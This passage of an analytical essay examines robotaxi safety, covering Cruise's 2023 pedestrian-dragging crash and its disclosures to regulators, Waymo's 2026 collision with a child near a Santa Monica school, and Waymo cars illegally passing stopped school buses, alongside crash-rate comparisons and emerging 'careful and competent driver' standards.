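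| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath | 0 |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Its software detects wheel slip and orders a stop | Slowing |
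| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

The robotaxi's software had detected a collision, and its response depended on where it located the impact. It was meant to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal collision with a person, but to pull over after a side collision. The software located the impact using the woman's last tracked position. The lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car when she was in front of it.

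Exponent called this mistake the root cause of the dragging. An error in the car's map made it worse. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but the map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop. One of the side cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never identified them as part of a person. The car stopped after 20 feet only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Koopman notes that the manoeuvre might otherwise have continued for as much as 100 feet.

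### Could the robotaxi have avoided hitting her?

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. Drivers take at least 1.1 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, but she landed in the lane only 0.78 seconds before the impact. A computer could have avoided her only by braking the instant she landed. Cruise's software took about half a second. Braking even slightly sooner might have made the impact less severe.

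Koopman thinks the better chances came earlier. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing in front of it, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. He argues that this apparently broke California law, under which a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk "shall reduce the speed" of the vehicle. The same sentence of the law also allows any other action necessary to protect the pedestrian, so Cruise would have had a counterargument.

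His engineering criticism is harder to answer. The software was tracking the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they might hit each other. After the Nissan hit her, it lost track of a person a few feet away. In internal discussions, Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman (2024) replied in a second article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, that it is quite foreseeable that a car will knock a pedestrian into another lane. He is right that a company can foresee the general type of event, even if no engineer would have written down this exact sequence.

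### What the technical report left out

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. This means only that the parts worked and the program ran as its designers intended. The design itself was inadequate. The term for this in ISO 21448, which had been in force for more than a year, is "functional insufficiency."

Neither report examined how Cruise had come to approve the design. Quinn Emanuel left the safety of the cars to people with engineering expertise. Exponent's engineers were hired to explain one crash, and the firm stated that a review of Cruise's "overall safety systems, culture, and technology" was beyond its scope. Each firm could therefore do its job properly without anyone assessing Cruise's safety engineering. This left a gap between the legal and technical assessments, though Cruise commissioned both reports and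 may have wanted no more than it got. Cruise also redacted much of Exponent's report before publishing it, so outsiders can't easily assess the safety engineering themselves.

Exponent went beyond sensors and software in one judgement, writing that an alert and attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". Compared with a human driver, the robotaxi therefore did about as well at avoiding the woman, but much worse once she was underneath it.

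Comparing total harm would have hidden this defect. According to Quinn Emanuel, the crash was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, cited the fleet's overall record when the company decided to keep its cars on the road afterward. But a fleet can have a good record and still follow a dangerous rule that has rarely applied. The human drivers on the street that night were not all attentive, since one had just hit a pedestrian and driven off. Still, a company that knows its cars may move with someone underneath them has a specific defect to fix, however well the average person drives.

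Cruise could fix the problem without much difficulty. Within a month it recalled 950 vehicles and reported developing a software update that would have kept the car still. The car could also have prevented the dragging by waiting for advice. Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to it within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

Cruise had faced months of criticism for cars that blocked traffic, and Koopman conjectures that it may therefore have programmed them to clear the lane immediately after a minor collision. The redacted report gives no reason except the aim of reaching a minimal risk condition. If Koopman is right, Cruise reduced one harm while increasing another. This was a poor tradeoff, because police and ambulances will close the lane anyway after a car hits a person. When emergency crews reached the woman, they asked Cruise's remote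 staff to keep the car exactly where it was.

The dragging also counts as harm under the narrowest definition, because the car physically injured a person during a manoeuvre that Cruise's engineers had programmed. Deciding that a car may move after it has hit somebody from the side involves a value judgement about blocked lanes and injured people. An ethicist might have questioned that decision, but so would a careful safety engineer who asked what would happen if the software misidentified the side of the impact. On the published evidence, this was mainly an engineering failure.

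### What Cruise told the regulators

Much of the anger at Cruise was about what it told regulators. At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, one of its directors messaged colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had received this news by the time staff briefed regulators later that morning. Notes from a preparatory meeting describe the dragging as "the biggest issue".

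Nobody from Cruise brought up the dragging in the briefings. They played, or tried to play, a 45-second video of the crash and waited for questions. Quinn Emanuel found that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from NHTSA and the DMV from seeing the video clearly, and neither agency asked about the dragging. That afternoon Cruise showed the same video, without interruption, to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, who had no power over the company's permits. They noticed the movement, had the video replayed several times and asked whether the car was moving with the woman beneath it, and Cruise confirmed that it was.

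Cruise showed reporters a shorter video that ended before the dragging and did not correct the impression this left. Its first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which supports this reading because it would be odd to do that while hiding the video from the DMV. But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. It also heard second-hand that an employee had said "we dodged a bullet" when the DMV failed to notice.

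Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, argues that Cruise misled the public and that this became intentional at some point, because the company chose not to correct its first statement after it knew what had happened. He judges this separately from the driving. He finds it concerning that the automated system failed, and outrageous that the company tried to cover up the failure and that the Nissan's driver fled. He also objects to "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" as a summary, because it leaves out the human driver who hit her first.

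The regulators' actions can be separated in the same way. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October on the grounds that the cars might be unable to respond safely in incidents involving pedestrians and that Cruise had failed to disclose the pull-over. NHTSA's investigation and the recall that followed concerned how the cars behaved. The CPUC's proceedings concerned what Cruise had told it and the public, and Cruise offered $75,000 to settle them.

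Koopman thinks the DMV was arguably reacting more to being misled than to the crash. The three-week delay before the suspension fits either explanation, because the DMV could not judge the dragging until it knew about it. The DMV's first ground for the suspension would still have applied if Cruise had been open from the start, although the department might then have accepted a smaller fleet or a quick software fix, as it had in August.

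After the incident, Vogt resigned and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The injured woman reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The separation between teams explains part of Cruise's silence about the dragging. Two of the four employees who met the city's officials had never seen the full video, and one described the moment when the car moved again as a "jolt of lightning". The chief legal officer briefed officials without knowing about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel recommended that both a regulatory lawyer and a senior engineer or safety officer approve every future accident report. That would have helped the people who did not know about the dragging, but it would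 have done less about those who had called it their biggest issue and then waited to be asked.

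## The Waymo robotaxi that struck a child near a school, 2026

Exponent had judged Cruise's robotaxi partly by comparing it with an attentive human driver. Waymo made a similar comparison after one of its robotaxis hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. She had minor injuries. Waymo said that a fully attentive human would have hit her at more than twice the speed, and presented the crash as evidence of its cars' safety. The comparison depends on how fast the hypothetical human is assumed to have been driving before the girl came into view.

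### A crossing at drop-off time

The crash happened at about 8:30 a.m., in daylight on a dry road, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The robotaxi had just let out a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school and was empty when it turned left onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queueing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle in front, a large SUV. The robotaxi, coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and did not need an ambulance.

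The speed limit where the robotaxi hit the girl was 25 mph, and the car was well under it. But a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier, a distance that a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. If she had crossed three car lengths nearer the school, the same speed would have been illegal. The NTSB's account does not give the car's speed inside the school zone.

The car behaved better after the impact than Cruise's had. It stopped almost immediately and stayed there while a remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services. The agent later directed it to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

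Five days after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency wanted to know whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" in those surroundings, how Waymo intended its cars to behave near schools, and whether they obeyed the speed limits there.

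Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026. The NTSB's March account describes the crash but makes no finding about recklessness, and it leaves every aspect of the crash under investigation. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) nevertheless reported that the NTSB had concluded in March that the robotaxi did not behave recklessly.

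### Waymo's comparison with an attentive human

Waymo gave its account in a blog post, *A commitment to transparency and road safety*. It said the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, braked hard and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The company called the lower impact speed a demonstration of "the material safety benefit of the Waymo Driver", its name for its automated driving system.

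If both numbers are right, the difference matters a great deal to the child, because a car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. At 6 mph, a car has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph.

Waymo did not name the model, but it was probably NIEON, short for "Non-Impaired, with Eyes always on the cONflict". NIEON is a reference driver model, meaning a simulated driver that engineers use as a standard of comparison. Waymo has used it for years to judge how well its cars avoid collisions. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, also linked the company's statement to NIEON.

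### How NIEON reacts and brakes

Older methods of reconstructing crashes often gave every driver a fixed reaction time. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* that this fails because people's reactions depend on the situation. Their model, developed at Waymo, treats a reaction as a change of belief. A driver who expects a clear lane, for example, reacts once enough surprising evidence has built up to change that expectation.

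To apply this, analysts mark when the surprising event starts and when the evidence for it is complete. In Santa Monica, they might mark the moment the girl first became visible and the moment it was plain that she was running into the lane. The time between the two is the ramp-up time, and the model predicts the driver's response time from it with a straight line:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

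If the intercept were 0.5 seconds and the slope 0.5 (both invented numbers), a driver would respond in 0.7 seconds to a danger that took 0.4 seconds to become clear, and in 1.5 seconds to one that took 2 seconds. Waymo estimated the real values from recordings of crashes and near-crashes in which human drivers had their eyes on the road.

The modelled driver then brakes. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a 2022 Waymo paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, braking increases by 30 metres per second squared each second until it reaches 8.3 metres per second squared, which takes a little over a quarter of a second. The simulation also tries swerving left and swerving right while braking. Waymo's testers use whichever of the three manoeuvres works best, which overstates how well a human would do, since a real driver has to choose before knowing the result.

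NIEON is also a demanding standard in other ways. The driver it models never looks at a phone or gets tired, and Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that no such driver exists. But the modelled driver has the same speed and position as the automated car until the conflict begins, and can respond only from then on. If Waymo used NIEON in the usual way, its attentive human was also travelling past the school queue at 17 mph.

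### What the model's tests can show

Scanlon and colleagues tested the model on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They replaced one of the original drivers with Waymo's software in simulation and looked at the crashes in which that driver had to respond to someone else's surprising move. There were 36 of these, excluding cases where another vehicle hit the car from behind.

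In 20 of the 36, the software avoided the crash without any emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing early. The other 16 needed urgent braking or steering, and the researchers ran these again with NIEON taking over at the start of the conflict. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the 16 crashes, and NIEON prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury in those conflicts by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON.

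This is reasonable evidence that a car that reacts at least as well as NIEON would prevent many serious injuries. It is weaker evidence about the Santa Monica collision, because the software and NIEON both avoided all seven conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and oncoming vehicles. We therefore can't use those cases to estimate how much harder an attentive human would hit a child. The six crashes that NIEON failed to prevent all involved a vehicle turning left across another's path.

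The study also shows that NIEON leaves out much of what prevents crashes. Good driving before a conflict arose prevented more of the crashes than emergency manoeuvres did, but NIEON copies that earlier driving from the car under test. In one Chandler crash, the real driver had been going just below the speed limit, while Waymo's software drove at the limit. NIEON used the higher speed and had a slightly higher injury risk than the real driver had faced.

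Waymo's engineers wrote that NIEON does not account for "managing occlusions", which means allowing for what a parked van or a queue of cars might be hiding. They asked readers to treat the comparison only as an evaluation of how the car acted after a conflict had begun, and suggested building a second model for the driving before it. The blog post about the Santa Monica crash mentions none of these limits.

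### How much the approach speed matters

The inherited speed is important because the robotaxi would have avoided contact if it had approached about 1 mph slower and braked equally hard from the same point. Over a given distance, constant braking reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its starting speed. The robotaxi slowed from 17 mph to about 6, a reduction of 17² − 6² = 253. A car approaching at √253 mph (about 15.9 mph) or less would therefore have stopped without hitting the girl.

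The same method works for the attentive human. If both drivers brake at NIEON's maximum, Waymo's figure of 14 mph implies that the human starts braking about a quarter of a second later than the robotaxi did. A driver who approaches more slowly travels less far during that delay. For an approach speed of *v* mph, the square of the human's speed at contact is *v*² + 9.4*v* − 253. The coefficient 9.4 makes an approach at 17 mph end in contact at 14 mph.

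| Approach speed (illustration) | Contact speed if braking starts when the robotaxi's did | Contact speed if braking starts a quarter of a second later |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 16 mph | 2 mph | 12 mph |
| 15 mph | No contact | 11 mph |
| 13 mph | No contact | 6 mph |
| 12 mph | No contact | 2 mph |
| 11 mph | No contact | No contact |

A human driver who approached at 13 mph would have hit the girl about as hard as the robotaxi did, despite reacting later. On these figures, the robotaxi did better than the attentive human driver only if that driver would have passed the queue at more than 13 mph.

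The table assumes constant braking on the same road, no swerving, and the same distance between the car and the girl when she appears. The last assumption is the weakest, because a slower car would have been somewhere else when she stepped out, and she would have been at a different point in the road when it arrived. A later arrival might well have helped in this crash, because she had almost cleared the car's path. She was crossing from its left, and it hit her near its right headlight.

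In another crash, slowing down could put a car in the way of somebody it would otherwise have passed. Something similar happened in Waymo's simulations. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a software version that braked earlier and harder for crossing pedestrians than the previous version, which had braked lightly and passed close by. The new version had more simulated collisions, but Waymo kept it because it still met the company's targets and behaved more cautiously. The table therefore shows how sensitive the outcome was to speed, but it cannot establish what would have happened at 15 mph.

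### Was 17 mph careful enough?

Waymo's case rests on what the car did after the girl appeared, and it is strong on that point. The car quickly started braking and lost most of its speed. It was also going 8 mph below the limit, which a defender could cite as evidence that it was already driving cautiously.

A week after the crash, Koopman argued that people should compare the robotaxi with a careful driver who adjusts to the risks already in view. At drop-off time, with stopped cars along the road outside a school, a child stepping out from between them is an ordinary event, and a careful driver would slow down before seeing one. He objected to Waymo's word "suddenly" because a pedestrian coming out from behind an SUV could hardly appear any other way. He thought Waymo should have been especially careful around children because federal investigators were already looking into its robotaxis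 for passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened a further query into that problem in November.

Koopman conceded that nobody outside Waymo knew whether the car had adapted to its surroundings. He assumed it had not, because he thought the company would have said so if it had. The speed of 17 mph fits either possibility, since the software may have chosen a low speed because of the queue, or the car may still have been accelerating to 25 mph after turning the corner. Records of the car's speed over the previous ten seconds and of the software's planned speed for the rest of the street would help distinguish the two.

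Koopman's objection does not depend on knowing that this girl would run out. The school, the time of day and the row of stopped cars were all apparent beforehand, and the robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger there. Hindsight is still a danger, because after almost any collision someone can calculate a slightly lower speed that would have prevented it. A car that tried to rule out every hidden pedestrian would also barely move.

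Researchers could test part of the disagreement by measuring how fast attentive people drive past the same queue on an ordinary school morning. Waymo's comparison with a human is fair if most pass at 18 mph, but misleading if most pass at 12 mph. The measurement would not show whether those drivers are themselves going too fast.

On the available evidence, Koopman is right about the comparison. Waymo showed that its car reacted faster than an attentive human who had approached the same way, and presented this as a broader safety benefit. It remains unclear whether the approach itself was careless.

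### The careful and competent driver in British law

British law sets the standard of driving that Koopman has in mind. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles for deciding which self-driving vehicles may use the roads. The principles must aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that make the roads safer overall. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for whether a human is driving safely.

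The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, had put forward three possible standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. The people they consulted agreed only that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general. When the government later proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents thought the standard was too low, and others doubted that the vehicles could meet it.

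The government published its ten draft principles in June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). Several bear directly on the Santa Monica crash. A vehicle should obey traffic law, predict hazards and respond to them proactively, adapt its driving to the conditions, and be considerate around people at greater risk, including children. Another principle covers dealing safely with emergency services, which had been a concern for San Francisco's fire department in 2023.

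Under the sixth principle of the British draft, self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for everyone and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This goes further than section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, which does not clearly forbid moving a car 30 cm closer to cyclists to reduce total injuries. An assessor applying the British principle could object to the cyclists' extra risk, although the developer could still dispute whether it is disproportionate.

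For practical reasons, the draft contains no numerical target, such as 50% fewer collisions than human drivers. The department said that few self-driving vehicles are running in Britain, so small trials would not produce enough data to show that a vehicle had met such a target. Collision rates also vary between types of road and are available only after the vehicles are in use. The department therefore decided to look for behaviours that examiners can test before then. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) had warned in its response to an earlier consultation that aggregate comparisons with human drivers "risk masking important differences".

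According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), consultation on the draft ran until 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final principles before Parliament in 2027. The government expects the full set of rules by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary documents.

The United Nations body that writes international vehicle regulations has drafted a similar standard, which would require automated driving systems to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers would also have to produce a safety case, run a system for managing safety within the company, and monitor vehicles on the road. In June 2026 the Department for Transport expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

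### Turning "careful" into a test

The phrase "careful and competent" combines a technical judgement with a moral one. Competence is mostly skill, such as braking quickly. Care includes giving enough weight to other people's safety when choosing a speed, so a driver with perfect reflexes can still be careless.

A driving examiner can apply both parts at once. Britain's driving test agency has worked with the country's vehicle approval authority to adapt the examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch authority is considering a standard based on someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. An examiner riding in a robotaxi can fail it for passing a school queue too fast, even if no child steps out. NIEON could not flag that drive because no conflict began.

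However, the standard is much vaguer than a stopping distance. Participants in the department's six public workshops often found the phrase ambiguous, and its call for evidence produced no clear definition either. A developer still has to turn "careful" into a speed, which involves a trade-off. Passing a 40-metre queue at 12 mph rather than 17 adds about two seconds to the passenger's trip. Most people would probably accept that delay outside a school at 8:30 a.m., but perhaps not beside every row of parked cars in a city. In Santa Monica the authorities had already set a 15 mph limit on the street in front of the school, but it didn't apply in this case because it ended 40 feet too soon.

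Engineers have already narrowed the phrase "competent and careful driver" once. UN Regulation 157, the earlier rule for cars that keep themselves in lane, also uses it. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the regulation represents that driver with two performance models, one based on reaction time. Testers then run simulated scenarios and check whether the automated car avoids the collisions that the model avoids. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024), Reddy, Nassif and colleagues complained that simulated testing in general still centred on collision avoidance and lacked a full way to evaluate good driving.

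The British draft could have the same problem. Under its tenth principle, any data on human drivers should come from people who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". That description fits NIEON closely, and a driver could meet all three conditions and still pass the school queue at 25 mph. The department noted that one operator's "ideal human driver" might resemble a careful and competent one "under some definitions". If assessors accepted such a model as sufficient evidence, they would mistake competence for care. The principles on anticipating hazards and protecting children should prevent this if assessors test them separately.

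In June 2026, Waymo introduced a broader model called ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with Delft University of Technology (Waymo, 2026). ReD continually updates its estimate of what other road users will do and chooses its own manoeuvres. Waymo calls it a "careful, competent human driver benchmark" and says it can model how a driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether. NIEON lacked this ability. Waymo has released ReD's research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can examine it. In its announcement, Waymo does not say how fast ReD would have driven past the school.

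A better model would not settle who decides how careful the reference driver should be. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) discloses that Waymo employed several of the researchers behind ReD and funded part of the university's work. The company has already made such decisions for NIEON. Kusano and colleagues explain that they gave the model a faster response when the other party was a pedestrian or cyclist, because those collisions are more likely to be severe. They also compared the car with the model separately for 35 types of conflict, so that good results in one could not hide bad results in another. Both choices protect people outside the car, but Waymo made them for a test of its own car.

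The separation between engineers and ethicists explains little of what went wrong in Waymo's account of the crash. Waymo's engineers had published a warning in 2022 about what the comparison leaves out. The company's blog post used their number without that warning, when Waymo had an obvious interest in a favourable figure. Choosing an approach speed near a school is also ordinary work for a safety engineer, and Waymo's other methods, including hazard analysis and simulated drives, may have covered it. If NHTSA obtains those assessments, it can find out whether anyone at Waymo had decided how fast a robotaxi should pass a line of cars with children getting out.

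## Waymo robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

When a Waymo robotaxi hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, federal officials were already investigating the company because its cars kept driving past stopped school buses. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road where drivers can't see them. Waymo's cars broke this rule repeatedly for months without a reported collision. Over the same period, Waymo published figures showing that its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Both the violations and the low injury crash rate appear to be real, so the case tests whether a good crash record is enough to call a fleet safe.

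### From the Atlanta video to the recall query

In September 2025, the Atlanta station WXIA-TV aired video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus (Michigan Public, 2025). According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street to the right of the bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency thought earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

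In Austin, Texas, school bus cameras were recording more of these incidents. By 24 November the school district had documented 19 and asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school. Topka (2025), NHTSA's head of defect investigations, asked Waymo in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would do so. Government Technology quoted a letter from the district about a car that passed a bus moments after a student had walked in front of the car, and "while the student was still in the road". Waymo refused to restrict its service near schools at those hours, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

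In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, and the release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way. This was an engineering error, and a test with a stopped school bus before the release might well have caught it.

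Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board reviewed the problem, considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on a recall. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. The company reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

Waymo spent four hours testing two of its cars with seven school buses, but the official who provided the buses said "another two or three violations" followed, according to an article in the Oregon Legislature's files. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reports that the Austin district's count of violations reached 20 in December, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that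 it reached 24 by mid-January. The NTSB then began its own investigation.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a procedure for checking whether a recall has fixed a defect. NHTSA wrote in its record of the query that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. Claims Journal reported that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

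The update did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The faulty release was on the road for only about two months before the update, while NHTSA's count of later incidents covers almost a year, and the fleet was growing. Waymo's reply also calls for some caution, because schools close for much of the summer and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a witness catches the violation.

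### The wrong answer from remote assistance

One of the later incidents had a different cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus was stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way on the same undivided road.

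The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. While it waited, three others passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed, this time in the lane to the Waymo car's right, before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus hit anyone.

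Remote agents only advise a car and do not steer it, but on East Oltorf Street one wrong reply from an agent sent a car past the bus after it had correctly stopped. Waymo's November update was meant to keep cars from moving off when their software classified them as being in the way. Even a complete fix for that fault would not have stopped this car from driving on.

A safety engineer would normally ask what happens if an agent gives a wrong answer. Waymo could have required a second agent to confirm that a car may pass a bus, or kept the car still for as long as its cameras detected a stop arm. NHTSA had asked Waymo 40 days earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), how its software and remote agents decided whether a car could pass a stopped bus, and why the company believed this complied with the law. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered "No".

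Human drivers in the other five vehicles broke the same law at the same bus, so comparing Waymo with perfect drivers would be unfair. Waymo had said that its cars were better than human drivers around school buses, but Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimated that they were "perhaps 10x worse". Settling this would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars had encountered, as well as how many they had passed. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number encountered, but neither has published it.

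### Waymo's crash record

Waymo regularly compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its latest update covers more than 270 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death and 82% fewer causing any injury. The reductions through March, over 220.6 million miles, are almost the same.

The table gives the March figures as crash counts. The expected counts are the number of crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The last column is a rough calculation using the exact Poisson method, a standard way to estimate how far a count might vary by chance. It treats the human figures as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

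| Type of crash, to March 2026 | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | 94% | 82% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 371 | 66 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Any reported injury | 863 | 156 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 81 | 6 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference. The fairness of the comparison is a bigger question. Waymo takes its figures for human drivers from police reports of crashes involving passenger vehicles on similar roads, excluding motorways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury figure for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It does not adjust for the time of day.

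The comparison group is all human drivers in those areas, including drunk and tired ones. This is a much lower standard than the attentive driver Waymo used to defend its car in Santa Monica. The group also includes people in old cars without modern safety equipment. A Swiss Re and Waymo study of insurance claims partly addressed this by also comparing Waymo's cars with the newest human-driven cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than the newest cars and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

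Other research also finds fewer crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a peer-reviewed 2025 comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in which the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's own researchers made that comparison, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, as reported in Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The exception was Austin, where Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own data, which run to 2026, show 79% fewer injury crashes there.

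### How a fleet can pass the net risk test

A fleet passes the usual test of net risk if it is expected to cause less total harm than human drivers would over the same distance. Germany's ethics commission recommended this test in 2017 as a condition for approving driverless cars.

The test has advantages because it counts everyone's injuries and lets a new technology replace a worse one before it is perfect. Waymo relied on this reasoning when it announced the school bus recall. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer said that the company had "12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers", and that high standards also meant recognising when its cars should do better.

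But illegal passes barely affect the total number of injury crashes. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles in a year at the injury rates Waymo published in March. It would have about 142 injury crashes, and human drivers would have about 782 over the same distance. Suppose its cars also illegally pass 100 stopped school buses, and one such pass in 1,000 injures a child (both numbers are invented). The passes would add a tenth of one injury crash to the total. The fleet would have to pass 640,000 buses, and injure 640 children, before its total matched that of human drivers.

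The reported passes have no effect on Waymo's published record, because it counts only crashes and none of the passes caused one.

A long driving record can also come from software that is no longer in use. Koopman asked whether the school bus failures were new or had always been there, and pointed out that if they were new, Waymo had driven its earlier miles with different software. According to the recall report, the behaviour appeared only with the August release, so the more than 100 million miles driven before then could not have shown how the cars would behave around school buses afterwards.

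### Objections from Koopman and Widen

In their work on redefining safety, Koopman and Widen argue that lower total harm is not enough. One of their objections is that a fleet can reduce the total by moving risk onto other people, as in their example of a system that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Waymo's figures are a good answer to the simplest version of this objection, since injury crashes with pedestrians fell by even more than injury crashes in general. But the figures don't show whether risk also fell for children getting on and off school buses, a group so small that its risk could rise several times over without changing the figure for pedestrians.

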